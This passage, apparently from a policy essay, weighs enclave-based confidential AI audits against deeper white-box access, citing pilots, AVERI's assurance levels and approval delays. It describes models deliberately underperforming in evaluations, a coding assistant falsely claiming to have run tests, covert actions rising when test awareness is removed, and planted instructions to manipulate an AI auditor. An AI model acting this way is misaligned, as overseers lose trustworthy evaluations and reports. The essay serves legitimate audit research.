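Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could help with more advanced models. If a model tried to alter its weights, its sandbox or the software running the test, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the run would stop. This might catch a model that tampers with the test, but not one that answers more carefully, because answering carefully doesn't change any code. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that deliberately underperform in evaluations, but none of their protocol's six security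 goals addresses them.

### What the benchmark measures

Keeping prompts secret removes one important source of error. Trask and colleagues cite research showing that scores rise when test questions leak into training data, and that the effect is stronger with more leakage and larger models. A fresh set of prompts avoids this, but the prompts still have to represent the risks that matter.

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version of the benchmark that AVERI used. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that several frontier models earned "Good" or "Very Good" safety ratings on AILuminate under standard use. When testers used adversarial prompts to get around the models' safeguards, safety fell for every model tested. A good result on ordinary prompts is therefore weak evidence of how a model would respond to a determined attacker. Trask and colleagues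 list the hazards that AVERI's prompts covered, but do not say whether any of the prompts were adversarial.

Secrecy also makes a benchmark harder for outsiders to criticise. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2024) warn that private evaluators may have financial conflicts of interest, and may introduce bias even when they act in good faith. They were writing about companies such as Scale AI, not Trask's work, but the concern about bias applies to any closed test. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI representatives belonged to the MLCommons working groups that wrote the criteria for an unsafe answer. This may have made AVERI's grading more expert, but readers cannot check the grading because the prompts and answers remain private.

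Readers have no results to examine. Isaac and colleagues direct them to the technical paper for the pilot's "methodology and findings", but neither that paper nor OpenMined's announcement gives scores, the number of prompts or the running time. MINT Research, which summarised AVERI's own pilot report, describes the confidential report to Google as qualitative with a small quantitative part. It also gives no prompt count or running time for the Gemini test.

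Even a perfect score leaves some uncertainty, which shrinks as the number of prompts grows. If a model gives no unsafe answers to *n* prompts drawn at random from the requests of interest, the true rate of unsafe answers could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. That limit is about 3% for 100 prompts and 0.3% for 1,000.

Confidential results also allow selective reporting. Trask and colleagues themselves point to a company that tested 27 private versions of its model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the best scorer. MINT Research says the company was Meta and that the tests took place before the release of Llama 4. An enclave would not stop a company from commissioning several double-blind tests and announcing only the one that went well. A public log like the one in Attestable Audits would make this harder if it recorded every test.

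## Is privacy-preserving access enough for a deep audit?

In the Gemini pilot, evaluators sent prompts to a model and received its answers. Many researchers who study AI audits think an auditor also needs to look inside the model and the company that built it.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues made this case in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), two years before the pilot. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next token. White-box access lets an auditor examine or alter the model's internals, including its weights and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, training data and the company's own test results.

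Their paper lists OpenMined's mock-asset method among the ways a company could safely give remote auditors deeper access, so it is not an attack on Trask.

### What auditors gain from looking inside

A language model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can test, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter. She may find failures this way, but she can't show that none remain.

White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient. An auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to find inputs that make the model fail. She can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further. Safety training often hides a harmful ability without removing it, and a few new examples can bring it back. Fine-tuning therefore helps show what someone who stole the weights could do with them.

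Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, she can compare its answers to conservatives and liberals, but she may miss the questions that would reveal pandering. If she has access to the model's activations, she can train a classifier on them to tell which kind of user the model is talking to. If the classifier fails, she has stronger evidence that the model isn't adjusting its answers. Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are still imperfect.

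Documents and data help an auditor trace a problem to its cause. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

A company's staff can also help auditors. After an early audit by the evaluation organisation METR, Anthropic said it could have helped METR find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about METR's approach. Double-blind testing makes such help harder because the company can't see which prompts failed.

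*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box access. It treats such access as the minimum for an informative audit, and notes that black-box access works for any kind of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. But it does not settle when an auditor needs deeper access.

OpenMined's *Response to the NTIA on AI Accountability*, a submission to a US government agency, argues that auditors want "access to answers, not data". That is reasonable when auditors already know their question, as the researchers at Dailymotion did, but less convincing when they need to look through the data to work out what to ask. OpenMined doesn't claim that black-box testing is enough, however. In *Model Access for Evaluations*, it welcomed a policy brief from the think tank Pour Demain that called such testing insufficient and cited OpenMined's 2024 pilot as part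 of the solution.

### AVERI's four levels of assurance

AVERI, which later ran one of the Gemini tests, published a more demanding account of auditing in January 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Casper co-wrote it, as did four AVERI staff who later co-wrote the paper on the Gemini pilot with Trask. The people asking for deeper access and the people testing enclaves therefore overlap.

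Each level in the table includes the access granted at the levels above it.

| Level | Access to models and systems | Access to the company | Time and estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | API access to several versions, with reasoning text and token scores; ability to switch off safety filters | Written statements, an organisation chart, interviews with key staff | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 |
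| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use | Safety documents, records of decisions and incidents, some training data, interviews across departments | Months; $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring | Authority to examine any system or decision and interview all relevant staff; internal messages about safety | Several years; several million dollars a year |
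| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; inspection of weights, training data and deployment settings | Several independent teams with full access; short-notice inspections and interviews | Continuous; several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider the two highest levels not yet feasible. Even AAL-2 assumes that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor.

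They want auditors to assess whole companies because an accurate finding about one model can mislead people about the rest. A company might have a well-controlled public product and a riskier model that only its staff use.

As Trask and colleagues describe it, the Gemini pilot gave evaluators less than AAL-1 requires. They report tests of one model, using prompts and answers. They don't mention access to other versions, token scores, a way to switch off safety filters, or interviews about how Google manages risk. These limits are unsurprising in a trial of a confidentiality method, but they mean the pilot is not evidence that the method can support a deep audit.

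The Dailymotion trial gave researchers records of how a deployed system had treated real users, which an API could not provide, but the company had prepared the records.

### What an enclave could add

Some of these limits come from how the pilots were run rather than from the technology. In the 2024 rehearsal with Anthropic and the UK institute, a researcher could propose any Python code, including outside packages. Trask and colleagues only ran the model and collected its answers, but both sides could in principle have approved code that read its activations.

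Pour Demain has since tried this with a different platform. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a test on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, running on eight NVIDIA H200 processors. Pour Demain used vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute that copies a model's activations as each layer runs. The enclave protections slowed GLM-5.1 by 33.4% with the tool attached and by 6.7% without it.

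The difference arises because a graphics processor normally records the sequence of operations for a token and replays it with one instruction. The tool can't read activations during a replay, so the main processor has to send each operation separately, and the enclave encrypts that traffic. On another model, the tool and the slower mode it requires increased the running time from 0.445 to 1.567 seconds without an enclave. Adding the enclave increased it to 2.168 seconds.

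McCann-Sayles and Verma wrote for Tinfoil, which sells the platform, so they have an interest in the result. Still, the test makes computing overhead a weak objection to this kind of white-box work.

Leakage is harder to solve. Casper and colleagues warn that some combinations of weights and activations could let an auditor reconstruct parts of the model. A company therefore has a legitimate reason to restrict what leaves the enclave, but each restriction may remove something the auditor needs. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes a standard interface for studying a model's internals and a controlled exit for the results. According to the paper, the underlying hardware is ready for use, but developers still have to build and test the interface.

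Analyzing records in an enclave can't replace interviewing staff, such as an engineer who was told to ignore a warning. Attestation can prove that approved code ran on a particular file, but it can't prove that the company handed over every relevant file, including any that are more damaging.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could also detect omissions by comparing a company's total computing use with the models it has disclosed, sampling logs at random, and offering whistleblowers protection and rewards. At AAL-4, auditors would also rely on hardware attestation and cryptographic records, so the most thorough audits would need privacy tools as well as inspectors.

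### Following a suspicion

Audits become harder to run remotely when each test depends on the previous result. Suppose an auditor suspects that a coding assistant falsely claims to have run tests. She submits code that gives the model 500 tasks and counts its false claims. The company approves the code, and the enclave returns a count of ten.

To find out whether the model was lying or confused, she wants to read its reasoning in those ten cases. But the approved code released only a count, and in the 2024 design the enclave deletes everything else after delivering the result. She has to submit a second request and rerun the tasks, which may produce different failures.

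This time she receives the transcripts. In several, the model remarks that the task looks like a test, so she wonders whether it would make more false claims if it didn't suspect one. She could test this by editing such remarks out of its reasoning. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that when Apollo and OpenAI did this with o3, the model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. The auditor can't edit the assistant's reasoning through an ordinary API, so she needs the company to approve a third request.

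The model might also recognise a test without writing anything about it. Apollo Research cites a study in which Anthropic found unwritten signs of test awareness in its Mythos Preview model at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written signs. To look for the unwritten signs, the auditor needs a probe, a small classifier run on the model's activations.

The mock model helps little at this stage because its contents are invented. She can use it to check that her code runs, but she needs the real model to learn which layer contains the signal and whether her probe detects it. Each failed attempt on the real model may require another approval.

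Her requests also show the company what she suspects. She could black out some of her code, as PySyft allows, but the company might then hesitate to release activations to a program it can't fully read. If the probe does find deception, she will want to know which training data encouraged it and whether staff had noticed, and for that she will have to go back to documents and interviews.

An auditor with white-box access at the company's offices could change her code and rerun it without a new approval each time. Remote auditors could get some of this freedom if the company approved a set of tools in advance and let them choose the settings. This would work for later rounds of probing, but not for a test nobody had anticipated.

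*INTCC* (2026) describes a more flexible design for confidential computing in general. The user gives commands in one environment, while the sensitive data stay in a second environment that the hardware measures and attests. Results can leave only through approved functions, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that the user followed the rules but doesn't reveal what she was working on. An auditor could then change direction without telling the company why, although they would still have to agree on what kinds of results could leave.

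Another option is to put an AI auditor inside the protected environment. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes one that inspects private code and returns only yes-or-no answers. The auditor could follow leads without releasing what it read, but a human investigator who receives only a "no" has little idea where to look next. A company could also hide instructions in the code to manipulate the auditor. The design records such instructions in a signed transcript, which may expose the manipulation but doesn't prevent it.

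### Approval takes longer than computing

The 2024 rehearsal gives some idea of the delay. It took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which only 1 minute and 11 seconds were spent moving the assets, computing and delivering the result. The other 27 minutes or so were human work, with everyone on the same call and nothing confidential at stake.

Beers and Toner say running the evaluation took "under two hours" once the model and data were in the enclave. The shorter figure is more precise and comes from the people who ran the pilot. They also planned to assess how long each organisation took to get internal permission, but published no figure.

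If each new test took 27 minutes to agree on, an investigation with 20 successive tests would need nine hours of joint calls, which is manageable. If each approval took a working day, the same investigation would take 20 working days.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had one week. If each test had taken a day to approve, they could have run five in succession.

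Charnock and colleagues think enclaves could allow deeper access but are still too burdensome, partly because all parties must be online at once. This may overstate the problem, since the 2024 pilot's procedure has each side review the code independently, although the participants did share a call.

Trask and colleagues also see coordination as the main bottleneck. They hope to standardise attestation so that checking an enclave becomes as simple as looking for the lock icon in a web browser. This would save time on technical checks, but someone at the company would still have to read an unfamiliar test and decide whether to allow it.

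### The owner's power to refuse

A faster procedure doesn't help an auditor if the company refuses. Beers and Toner acknowledge that OpenMined's workflow gave model owners the right to approve or deny every research question in the deployments they describe. The companies that took part were willing, but others may not be.

They answer that the law should compel access. They point to the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a US bill that would require social media companies to share internal information with researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted. They also want legal protection for auditors, so that companies can't suspend their accounts or sue them. In their view, PETs strengthen the case for such laws because companies can no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive reasons to refuse.

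The EU code already asks companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't define the term. Apollo Research proposes that outside evaluators should normally get access equivalent to what the company's own evaluators had. Brundage and colleagues would also let auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. This would put some pressure on companies even without a new law.

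PETs could also work against deep audits if a company offered a double-blind test as a reason to withhold deeper access. No prominent critic appears to have made this argument against Trask or OpenMined. Casper and colleagues come closest, warning that weak audits can create false trust and help companies look responsible, and that today's black-box audits could become the accepted standard. They also cite Google's 2021 lobbying on the EU AI Act, in which the company said there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Google was arguing for black-box testing, not enclaves, but a company could make a similar argument for double-blind evaluations.

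Trask and colleagues say that some high-stakes evaluations require direct access to weights, including tests that probe a model's activations or change them to steer its behaviour. They add that this access tends to go to evaluators with close ties to the company, such as its own employees. For everyone else, the realistic alternative to an enclave is usually an API.

They also plan to support more remote work on model internals. In 2024 they proposed adding NNsight, a tool that lets researchers write experiments on a model's internals and run them remotely, while hiding parts of the architecture. Two years later, doing this without revealing the architecture was still one of their planned next steps.
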